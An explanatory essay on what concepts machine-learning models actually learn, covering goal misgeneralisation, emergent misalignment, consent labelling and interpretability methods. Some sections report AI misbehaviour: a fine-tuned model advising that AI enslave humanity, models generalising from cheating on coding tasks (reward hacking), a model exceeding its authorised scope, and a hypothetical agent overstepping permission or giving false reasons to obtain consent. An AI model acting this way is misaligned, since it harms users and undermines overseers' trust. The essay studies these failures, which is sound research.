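Changed conditions also can't explain why D'Amour's copies differed from one another. The copies were trained on the same data and tested on the same altered photographs, so the differences must come from what each copy learned. The distinction matters in practice too, because more levels with the coin at the end might make the CoinRun agent better at avoiding enemies, but they wouldn't train it to look for the coin.

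We should be careful about naming the rule a model has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it pass through the wall, and in all 114 trials it kept going right. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. One system can therefore contain two different rules, so it can be a simplification to say that a model learned a single concept.

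### From insecure code to harmful advice

A language model can pick up the wrong rule from a few examples in its prompt. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a large model from 2021, ten dialogues about evaluating an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and in each dialogue the computer asked for their values before giving the answer. When the researchers gave Gopher 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. The rule "ask at least one question before answering" fits all ten examples, though the prompt also said to give the answer once all the values were known.

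Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned version did so more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or otherwise unacceptable answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. In some answers it recommended that AI enslave humanity, and in others it gave violent advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

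The model may have learned a broader concept than the one the examples demonstrated. Every example fits both "write insecure code" and "harm the person asking". *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports control experiments that support this reading. The effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. If the model had learned only to write insecure code, the stated purpose should have made no difference. But a model that had fully adopted "harm the person asking" should have given bad answers to far more than 20 per cent of the questions. The model seems to have become more likely to do harm in many situations, without following a single rule.

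*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training, which had suppressed harmful answers the model could already give. The controls are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, under which fine-tuning on secure code should have done similar damage. But insecure code may undo safety training more directly than secure code does. One way to compare the explanations would be to ask the same questions of the model from before its safety training. If erosion fully explains the harmful answers, that earlier model's answers should resemble those of the fine-tuned model.

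Later work in 2025 gave some support to the broader-concept reading. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that was stronger in the misaligned models and associated with morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Changing the strength of this pattern changed how the models behaved. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthened a concept the models already had. Safety training might previously have suppressed that concept, so both explanations could be partly right. When Betley's study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, Nature Asia still said it was unclear how the behaviour spreads between tasks.

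It is also unclear why a model would learn the broad concept when a narrow one would be enough. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post, summarises research in which the general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one and was more robust to disturbance. If that is correct, broad misalignment resembles the hospital shortcut in that both improved the training score. According to the post, AI safety experts surveyed in advance did not predict the effect.

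That makes prevention difficult, because designers have to anticipate the broader concept. They could then add examples that separate the two rules, such as ordinary questions with helpful answers. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in an already misaligned model.

Designers can also change what the examples appear to demonstrate, as the educational version of the insecure code did. In late 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then behaved badly elsewhere. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, although they still learned to cheat. The researchers could write that instruction only because they knew the tasks rewarded cheating.

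## What does a language model learn when it learns consent?

Unlike default, consent has no later event that settles the label. Labeling an encounter as non-consensual whenever the person later complains can be wrong, because people may complain when they regret something they freely agreed to, and someone who never discovers a lie has nothing to complain about. The legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), suggests that some victims of fraud may also stay silent because they believe their "yes" was binding.

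Court verdicts don't solve the problem either. Sommers recounts that the jurors at Bill Cosby's second trial for sexual assault asked the judge for the legal definition of consent, and he told them that "the jury will decide what consent means to them". The verdict therefore depended on the kind of lay judgement that a designer gets from annotators.

### When a "yes" is not enough

Most legal and philosophical accounts of consent require more than agreement. The person must have the capacity to decide, know the relevant facts and choose freely. Consent also covers only certain acts, and in many settings the person can withdraw it.

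The scope of consent can be unclear even when everyone agrees on what was said. *Consent and Disagreement* (Bagchi, 2023) describes a man in Massachusetts who agreed in 2019 to buy a property. His wife applied for the mortgage, but she was hospitalized with COVID-19 before the sale closed, and he couldn't complete it on time. He hadn't understood his promise to cover such a disaster, but the seller had, and the court agreed with the seller. The buyer lost more than $180,000.

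The EU's General Data Protection Regulation includes several of these conditions in its definition of consent. Article 4(11) requires a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. "Freely given" covers voluntariness, "informed" covers knowledge and "specific" covers scope. Article 7 adds the right to withdraw at any time. Under this definition, a consent box that a website ticks in advance doesn't count, because leaving a box alone is not an affirmative action. It is less clear whether an employee can freely refuse an employer's request. The definition applies only to personal data, so a designer can't use it to determine when a patient has consented to surgery.

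Four stories from Sommers's experiments show how saying yes can differ from validly consenting. The last column gives the average answer when she asked members of the US public whether the person had consented.

| What happened | Condition that fails | Average rating of consent |
|---|---|---|
| A patient agrees to ankle surgery after the surgeon falsely says that insurance will cover it | Information | 67 out of 100 |
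| A woman agrees to sleep with a man who threatens to reveal her secret | Voluntariness | 31 out of 100 |
| A woman who can hardly stand after the drinks a man bought her agrees to sleep with him | Capacity | 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| A man lets police search his flat for drugs, but they are really looking for guns | Information and scope | 82 out of 100 |

Consent can also be withdrawn over time. Suppose a volunteer agrees to give blood every week for a study, and after the third week says she wants to stop. Her "yes" covers the first three samples but not a fourth. A single label for the whole story can't record this, so the designers should treat each blood sample as a separate instance and include what she had said by then. People can also consent without saying yes, as a patient usually does by holding out an arm to a nurse with a needle.

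A model could score well without learning any of these conditions. Suppose someone says yes in 900 of 1,000 stories, and the consent is valid in 860 of them. In the 100 stories without a yes, nobody consents. A model that treats every yes as consent would be right about 960 stories. It would be wrong about the 40 that involve lies, threats, drunkenness or exceeded limits, which are the main reason for building a consent classifier.

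### What the public counts as consent

Sommers wanted to know whether ordinary people share the standard view that deception invalidates consent. She wrote stories in which one person has a deal breaker, and another knows about it and lies to get a "yes". In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank tells her that he is single when he isn't. A hundred people rated from 0 to 100 whether Ellen had consented. The average was 77, and about a third gave the maximum. They also rated Frank's behaviour at 85 out of 100 for wrongness, so they weren't excusing him.

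Sommers found similar results for surgery, police searches, medical research and the sale of a house with termites. When she gave one story of each kind to a nationally representative sample, most people again judged that there was consent, and the ratings did not differ significantly between settings. So attitudes to sex can't fully explain the result.

To test whether the respondents only meant that Ellen had said yes, Sommers compared a lie about being married with a threat to reveal a secret. A separate group had already rated the two about equally wrong. The woman agreed in both stories, but the average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat. If people had been reporting only whether she said yes, the two ratings should have been about the same.

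Another experiment tested whether agreement obtained by deception matters morally. A surgeon operates on a patient's bunion while she is under anaesthetic for another procedure, knowing that she doesn't want the operation if she has to pay for it. In one version she has refused, and in the other she has agreed because he lied about her insurance. Consent ratings averaged 8 after the refusal and 42 after the lie. People also thought that the surgeon who lied deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes than the one who ignored her refusal.

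But 42 is below the midpoint, while a very similar lie about ankle surgery scored 67. When Sommers asked the people who had read about the lie to vote as jurors, 60 per cent said the surgeon had committed battery, which the question defined as intentionally touching someone without authorisation. So the answers depend on details of the story and on how the question describes consent. A designer who asks annotators "Did she consent?" could get different labels from one who asks "Did she authorise this?"

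People also think some lies undermine consent more than others. In a further experiment, the average consent rating was 79 when a man lied about being married, 46 when he lied about his HIV status, and 26 when he pretended to be his twin brother, who was the woman's boyfriend. This may be because people care more about who their partner is than about whether he is married, or because the partner's identity is part of what the woman agreed to.

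Sommers separated these explanations with stories in which the more important lie was about something less central to the act. In one, Brett volunteers for a medical examination in front of students because he wants to help them learn. He is lied to about either which part of his body the professor will examine or whether the students will learn anything new. Across three such stories, the 604 respondents thought the second kind of lie mattered more to the person deceived, but they saw more consent when that was the lie told. The public seems to judge consent by whether the person knew what the act was, even if their reason for agreeing to it rested on a false belief.

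It is hard to say which facts belong to the act itself. "Having my abdomen examined" and "helping students learn" both describe what Brett agreed to. Choosing the essential description by asking whether a lie about it defeats consent would make the explanation circular. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (Sommers, 2023) therefore looks for an independent measure in how people describe actions. A test based on the word "by", as in "he turned on the light by flipping the switch", predicted judgements of consent, but a test based on the phrase "basically doing" did not.

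Designers therefore have at least two concepts to choose between. On the standard account, a lie about anything the person had made a condition of agreeing defeats consent. On the lay account, the lie usually has to be about what the act is. The law doesn't consistently support either. The EU's definition requires consent to be informed, but Sommers cites a survey that found only seven US states where any fraud invalidates consent to sex.

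### Which concept do language models follow?

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated one of Sommers's experiments with eight language models. In the experiment, a customer buys an item to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. The shop clerk lies either about what the item is (a camera instead of a bicycle) or about whether it earns points. Like the story of Brett, this separates a lie about what matters more to the person from a lie about the act itself.

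Arbel used separate sessions of each model as the participants. A model has no memory of earlier sessions when a researcher accesses it through its programming interface, so a session that reads about the camera can't adjust its answer to fit one about the points. Arbel described 202 imaginary people, randomly assigned each to one of the two lies, and had all eight models play each person. That made 1,616 sessions, and he ran as many again without the descriptions. In each session the model rated, from 1 to 7, whether there was consent and how much the lie mattered to the customer. These are the averages for people and for the models that played a described person:

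| | Lie about the item | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Consent, models | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Importance of the lie, people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| Importance of the lie, models | 5.00 | 6.41 |

Seven of the eight models followed the lay pattern and attributed more consent after the lie about points. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no significant difference. If each model had been equally likely to follow the pattern or not, at least seven would have followed it about 3.5 per cent of the time. But the models probably learned from much of the same text, so their results aren't independent evidence.

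We can't tell from the order of the ratings whether the models learned from ordinary people or from lawyers. Arbel argues that a model reciting legal doctrine would have given the opposite order, because the law treats a lie as more serious when it matters more to the victim. That is true of only some doctrine. Sommers explains that courts have long distinguished "fraud in the factum", a lie about the act itself, from "fraud in the inducement", a lie about a reason for doing it, and have treated only the first as cancelling consent. A model that had learned this distinction from legal textbooks would also give lower ratings of consent after the lie about the item.

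The ratings themselves suggest that the models' concept of consent differs from people's. If an average above 4 counted as consent, the ratings from people in Sommers's study would mean that the customer consented after the lie about points but not after the lie about the item. The models' ratings would mean that he consented in neither case, which matches the standard account. The models' ratings for the two lies also differ by only about a third of a point, while people's differ by a full point. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models less likely to classify someone as having consented. He recommends using models to identify which factors matter to people, but not to measure how much each factor matters.

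Another of Arbel's experiments compared models with members of the public and people trained at elite law schools. In the scenario, a customer learns that a company charges $2.99 for each payment, which only the fine print allows, although a salesman and a flyer had promised no fee. In an earlier study, members of the public had seen more consent to such a fee than the legally trained group did. The models' average rating of consent fell about midway between those of the two groups.

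Sommers published her article in 2020, so the models' training data may include accounts of her stories and results, and Arbel acknowledges that he can't completely rule this out. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) addresses this problem with new stories written after the models' training data ended, though it studies rules rather than consent. In one of the original stories, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man's guide dog violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, and a badly behaved monkey does the reverse. The new stories include a service dog and a squawking parrot.

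In the first experiment, 115 people and four models judged whether someone had broken the rule. The rule's wording and purpose both affected the answers of the people and of every model, in the old stories and the new ones. Unexpectedly, people gave the wording slightly less weight in the new stories, and all four models shifted in the same direction. Memorising the published answers would not by itself explain the models' shift.

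This is good evidence against memorisation of exact answers. It is weaker evidence that the models can apply a rule to unfamiliar situations, because a service dog is very like a guide dog. Researchers could use the same method to study consent by writing new stories of deception and giving them to both people and models. But neither study shows what rule a model uses for consent in general. Arbel varied only the kind of lie and didn't test drunkenness or withdrawn consent. A model could judge lies as people do and still accept a "yes" given under threat. Even if a model agrees with most people, its answer may not be correct.

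Nunes and colleagues also found that the models' answers tended to vary less than people's, even after the researchers adjusted a setting that controls randomness. A designer who replaced annotators with a model might therefore see much less disagreement than there really is.

### How annotators shape the concept

Designers often settle disagreement among annotators by majority vote. In Sommers's story about ankle surgery, 66 per cent of respondents rated consent above the midpoint. If each annotator has a 66 per cent chance of answering yes, a majority of five will label the story as consensual 78 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so almost every time. If the designers intended the standard legal concept, that label is wrong, and hiring more annotators makes the error more consistent, so the labels gain reliability but not construct validity.

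A majority label also doesn't record how close the vote was, so a story on which annotators split 51 to 50 gets the same label as one on which they all agree. The designers could keep the individual votes and train the model to predict the split, so that users could at least see which cases are contested. But a hospital can't determine whether it may operate from a prediction that 66 per cent of people would see consent.

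High agreement among annotators can also mislead. Bagchi argues that the person who gives consent and the person who receives it often disagree because they know different things. The buyer in Massachusetts knew which risks he had in mind when he signed, but the seller knew only what the buyer had signed. Annotators all read the same description, so they may agree more than the two parties would. If the description comes from one side, as in a complaint or a defence statement, their agreement may reflect that side's choice of facts.

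One remedy is to ask annotators about each condition separately. For the ankle surgery, they could say whether the patient was able to decide, whether anyone threatened him, whether he knew what the surgeon would do, and whether he knew what it would cost. Most readers should agree on these answers even if they disagree about consent. The designers would then decide which answers make consent valid, and could derive either the standard or the lay label from the same data. Annotators may still disagree about how much pressure counts as a threat, but the designers would have to choose a norm openly instead of leaving the choice to a vote.

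Even a single annotator may not apply the same standard throughout. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014), Todd Kulesza and colleagues described "concept evolution", in which people's idea of a category changes as they label examples. Unlike in concept drift, the cases stay the same while the annotator's standard changes. Kulesza and colleagues let people put puzzling cases into named groups and decide later how to label each group, which made the labels more consistent.

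In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues found a related problem among developers grading the output of language models. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but worked out those criteria by grading. Some criteria depended on the outputs they had seen. If this is generally true, designers can't expect to write complete instructions for annotators before anyone has looked at the cases.

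Suppose an annotator counts every "yes" as consent in her first 200 stories. She then reads about a manager who threatens to dismiss an employee unless he agrees, and decides that pressure can invalidate consent. If she doesn't relabel the earlier stories, similar stories before and after that point will have different labels, which will look like noise. If all the family stories come before the change and all the workplace stories come after it, a model could also learn the false rule that pressure matters only at work.

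### Repairing a mismatch in conversation

Labelling fixes a concept before anyone uses the model, but users could also correct the model's interpretation during a task. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes a framework for doing this when the user and an AI system understand the same words differently. In its main example, a user asks for a poster to be "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the user wanted less text and bolder shapes. If the user replies "make it less childish", the system may change the colours and leave all the text.

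The paper calls such a difference conceptual misalignment. It describes each side's interpretation as a conceptual frame, which includes the attributes that seem relevant, their preferred values, how they depend on one another, any constraints, and which of them matter most. The system would show its frame to the user, who could make a "move", such as adding a missing attribute, changing a priority or suggesting a different comparison. For the poster, the user might add the amount of text as an attribute, or ask the system to think of a children's museum instead of a birthday party.

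The same approach could help with consent. Suppose a clinic asks a system to go through an advertising folder and remove photographs of patients who haven't consented. The system shows that it is treating any signed form as consent. A manager notices that many patients signed only for their medical records, and adds the form's purpose as an attribute. If the system hadn't shown how it was judging consent, she might have discovered the problem only when a patient complained.

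Subramonyam and colleagues developed the framework from cognitive theory, existing interfaces and worked examples. They don't assume that the frame a system displays accurately describes what happens inside it. The clinic's system could display the corrected rule and still keep some of the wrong photographs, so the manager would also have to check which photographs it keeps.

Consent also differs from the poster because the manager can't settle whether the patients consented, while the person who asks for a poster can settle what they want it to look like. The patients aren't part of the conversation, so the manager and the system could agree completely on a definition of consent that the patients, or a court, would reject.

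### Judging consent and acting with permission

So far the model has been judging stories about other people. An AI agent that sends emails or changes files for a user has to act within what that user has permitted, which requires more than judging stories correctly.

The reader of a story usually learns the important facts from the narrator, such as that the surgeon is lying. An agent is in the position of the person receiving consent, and Bagchi notes that this person often lacks facts that only the giver knows. The agent may therefore have to ask what the user meant. It also has to stay within the limits of her consent throughout a long task, and stop if she changes her mind.

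An agent's training may also reward it for exceeding its permission. Suppose a user asks an agent to sort her inbox and gives it access to her email account. If asked, the underlying model might correctly answer that a human assistant with the same instructions may not cancel her subscriptions. But cancelling them would keep the inbox tidy, and if training rewarded tidy inboxes, the agent might do it anyway. Training the model on more stories about consent might improve its answers without changing what the agent does.

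Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. A model that fails in this way might misidentify its limits, or it might be able to state them correctly and still exceed them.

The difference between the two concepts of consent also matters for agents. Suppose an agent asks a user for permission to delete some old files and falsely tells her that the disk is nearly full. She agrees, but she would have refused if she had known there was plenty of space. She knows what the agent will do and is wrong only about the reason. On the standard account, her permission is not valid. Most of Sommers's respondents would probably say that it is, even if they disapproved of the lie. An agent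 trained on majority labels could therefore learn that giving a false reason is an acceptable way to get permission. To prevent this, the designers would have to label such approvals as invalid even when most annotators disagree.

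## How can one test which concept a model has learned?

After designers decide what should count as consent and label every case accordingly, they still have to check that the model learned that concept. A lender, for instance, can't use accuracy on held-out loans to determine whether its model learned the rule "irregular work" or the rule "applied on paper", because the two always went together in its records.

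### Contrast pairs

The lender can separate the rules with contrast pairs, which are pairs of cases that differ in a single attribute. It starts with an applicant who has irregular work and applied on paper. It then changes the applicant's work, which should affect the prediction, and separately changes the form, which should not. At least four rules fit the old loans, and each gives a different set of answers:

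| Rule the model may have learned | Irregular work, on paper | Steady work, on paper | Irregular work, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular work | Default | Repay | Default |
| Applied on paper | Default | Default | Repay |
| Irregular work and applied on paper | Default | Repay | Repay |
| Irregular work or applied on paper | Default | Default | Default |

The lender needs to make both changes, because changing only the work would not distinguish the first rule from the third, and changing only the form would not distinguish the first from the fourth. This is Bruner's conservative focusing with the model in the experimenter's place, since the hidden rule is in the model and the tester chooses the cases.

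The lender only has to decide which changes should affect the answer, not find out whether these invented applicants would repay. Most models give a probability, so the result may be a matter of degree. Suppose the predicted risk falls from 60 to 35 per cent when the work becomes steady and from 60 to 50 per cent when the form moves online. The model relies mostly on work, but the form still adds ten points to this applicant's risk.

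A change in the score shows that the form matters for this applicant. If the score doesn't change, that shows only that the form doesn't matter for people like her, so the lender should repeat the test on applicants with different debts and histories. The lender also has to keep the details of each case consistent with one another. If it changes "irregular" to "steady" on the form but leaves months of uneven income in the bank records, the score may hardly change, and the lender could wrongly conclude that work doesn't matter.

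In 2020 Matt Gardner and colleagues had experts make small changes to test examples from ten language datasets, usually ones that changed the correct answer. Models did worse on the altered examples, by up to 25 per cent on some datasets. More recent models can also fail such tests. The 2026 thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* reports that a language model might accept "a person breathing" as plausible but reject "a dentist breathing". Every dentist is a person, so the change should make no difference.

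To test whether a model has learned the concept of consent, a designer could take a story in which someone says yes, add a threat made in an office, and then move the same threat to a family home. A model with the false rule that pressure matters only at work would respond correctly to the first change and wrongly to the second. For some pairs of stories, the designer must first choose which account of consent to use. A lie about whether a partner is married should change the answer on the standard account, but not on the lay account.

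### Defining a concept and misapplying it

We usually trust that someone who can define a haiku can also recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines why this trust is justified for people and whether it is justified for language models. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write bad haikus. A few well-chosen questions, which the researchers call a keystone, can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people actually have. But a model might misunderstand in ways people don't, so it could answer the keystone questions correctly and still get the concept wrong. The researchers call this a potemkin, after Potemkin's fake villages.

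"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model first defined the concept, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The model then had to say whether given examples fitted the concept, produce its own examples, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said that the word didn't rhyme.

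When models had defined a concept correctly, they failed on average 40 per cent of the generating tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. They also misclassified about 28 per cent of examples. The paper reports this as 55 per cent because on its scale 100 per cent means no better than guessing, which would get half of the answers right.

The researchers also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases. A model with a single mistaken rule would not contradict itself in this way, so at least some of the failures came from inconsistency.

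A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that the study has no human baseline. Students memorise definitions to pass exams and then can't apply them, so some people would also fail these tests. The post also objects to the doubling of rates in the paper, but it halves the figures for all three tasks, and the paper had doubled only the classification figure. Finally, it questions the examples of psychological bias, which were 40 posts from a Reddit thread, each labelled by behavioural scientists. If experts could reasonably disagree about how to label them, some of the models' "errors" may be noise in the labels.

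The lack of a baseline weakens the claim that no human would answer as the models did. It matters less to a designer who wants to know whether a correct definition shows that a model can apply the concept, because here a correct definition clearly didn't show that. Also requiring the model to classify several examples correctly only modestly improved predictions of its later answers.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates don't describe current systems. The rates varied widely between models, and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, contradicted itself in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. But when models wrote new questions, answered them and graded their own answers, the reasoning models were not clearly better. The grade was wrong or inconsistent 25 per cent of the time for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 19 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which is not.

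### Planets without gravity

Researchers can also test a concept by giving the model a new task that should be easy for anything that has learned it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with planetary motion. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force,

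*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. His law also answers questions that have nothing to do with predicting the next position.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in new systems (*R*² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using the correct forces for 1 per cent of the positions. It predicted the forces at the other positions poorly.

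They then fine-tuned it on thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. In five samples of test cases, the search returned five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when applied to a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

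We shouldn't conclude that the network contained five laws of gravity, because a search that has to describe inaccurate predictions will return some formula, however odd. The better evidence that the network hadn't learned Newton's law is that it couldn't extend a few examples of force to similar cases. A network that passed this test would have a bias towards Newton's law that was useful outside its original task. Failing the test doesn't prove that a network lacks anything like the law, since more fine-tuning might have brought it out.

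Vafa and colleagues also studied networks trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, which nearly always chose legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network seems to have learned to distinguish boards only by the moves they allow, which is a coarser concept than the position of the pieces but enough to predict legal moves.

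The researchers also tested three general-purpose models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other moments were poor, even though their training data surely included Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now more than a year old.

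The original network's failure depended partly on how the researchers had trained it. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could see and looked for different quantities in its internal activity:

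| Past positions available | *R*² for force | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions could fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done. When the network was given only two, its activity matched Newton's force much more closely. The network given 100 predicted better, so picking the most accurate model would have meant picking the one that represented force less precisely. But Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test, and their evidence comes from probes, which measure something different.

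### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's internal activity. To test whether a language model represents threats, for example, a researcher would collect 1,000 stories, half of which contain a threat. She would run each story through the model and record the activity at one layer as a vector **h**, perhaps of 4,000 numbers. She would then use 800 of the stories to find weights **w** and a constant *b* such that

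**w** · **h** + *b*

is positive for stories with a threat and negative for the others. Finally, she would check the answers on the remaining 200. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout. The probe is linear because it only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. For a quantity such as force, the probe predicts a number instead of a class.

The 200 held-out stories are essential, because with 4,000 weights a probe can usually fit any labels for 800 stories, including random ones. Even a probe that succeeds on new stories may not be detecting threats. If most of the threats occur in offices, it may have learned to detect offices. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a further check for properties of words, such as being a noun. The researcher gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. If it does almost as well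 as on the real property, the accuracy on the real property reflects the probe's ability to learn labels more than what the model has learned.

A good probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. The orbit network illustrates the difference. If **r**ₜ is a planet's position at time *t*, the force on the planet is approximately proportional to

**r**ₜ₊₁ − 2**r**ₜ + **r**ₜ₋₁.

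A linear probe can therefore read the force from a layer that contains the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, even if the network never used force to make the prediction. This might explain part of Liu's result for the network that saw two positions.

Vafa and colleagues also point out that a probe can't show which of several readable properties the model relies on. A network trained on chest X-rays could encode both lung shape and the hospital's imaging style, and probes might find both.

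To test for use, a researcher can remove the property and see whether the answers change. If **w** has length 1, replacing **h** with

**h** − (**w** · **h**)**w**

removes the part of the activity that points in the probe's direction. If the model then starts accepting a "yes" given under threat, its judgement probably depended on that direction. But the change may also have removed something correlated with threats. If its judgements stay the same, it didn't need that direction, although it may have the same information elsewhere.

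A failed probe is also only weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a property. Linear probes of an earlier Othello network did poorly at predicting whether each square held a black or a white piece, but well at predicting whether it held a piece belonging to the player about to move. The network represented the board relative to that player, which the first researchers hadn't thought to test.

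### Sparse autoencoders and steering

With a probe, the researcher must choose in advance what to look for. Examining neurons one at a time doesn't avoid this, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. A network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activity and letting the directions overlap.

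A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features without labels. It is a second network that turns the activity **h** into a much longer list of numbers **f**, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds **h** from that list. In a common version,

**f** = max(0, *W*ₑ**h** + **b**ₑ) and **ĥ** = *W*d**f** + **b**d,

and training minimises

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … ).

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding **h**, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Each number in **f** measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of *W*d is that feature's direction. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature.

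In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

The researchers then used steering, which means changing a feature's activity while the model runs to see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. If **d** is the feature's direction, they in effect replaced **h** with **h** + α**d**, where α sets the strength of the change. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model's replies identified the model as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public use this version, and its replies to all kinds of questions mentioned the bridge.

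Steering shows that the feature can cause behaviour, which a probe alone can't show. It doesn't establish that the feature has the same effect at normal strength, or exactly which concept it represents. A feature for San Francisco landmarks might also make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. To find out, researchers would need contrast pairs, such as descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge and of another red suspension bridge. If steering has no effect, the feature may be irrelevant to the behaviour tested, or other parts of the model may compensate.

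The lender could use the same method to look for its shortcut. If it found a feature that was active for paper applications, it could set that feature to zero and see whether those applicants' scores changed. But failing to find such a feature wouldn't rule out the shortcut. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

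Later work made researchers more cautious about sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained them on the same model activity with different random seeds, and in one large case only about 30 per cent of the features matched. The list of features therefore depends partly on the method. Google DeepMind researchers reported the same year that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared steering methods and found that telling the model what to do in the prompt worked best.

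*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, lists several other faults. Some features are never active, and others are duplicates. A general feature can also fail to activate on cases that a narrower one covers. For instance, a feature for debt might not activate on student loans because they have a separate feature. Anyone who took the debt feature to be the model's concept of debt would then get the concept's extension wrong. The survey also covers newer methods that follow features across several layers. Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss, and they warn that partial understanding can produce false confidence.

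### Do models organise concepts as people do?

Researchers can compare how a model and people arrange many concepts, instead of testing one concept at a time. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions and asked for the matching word, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Llama 3 70B, their main model, got 79.5 per cent right with one example in the prompt and 89.5 per cent with 24.

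They then recorded the model's internal activity for each description and used it to calculate how similar each pair of concepts was. These similarities changed little when the prompt contained different examples, as long as it contained enough of them. Across 67 models, those that were good at the task arranged the concepts more like one another than weak models did.

The arrangement also resembled people's. The model's similarities correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for an older set of word vectors. In another test, people looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's similarities predicted their choice 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The study also reports a close match with patterns of brain activity.

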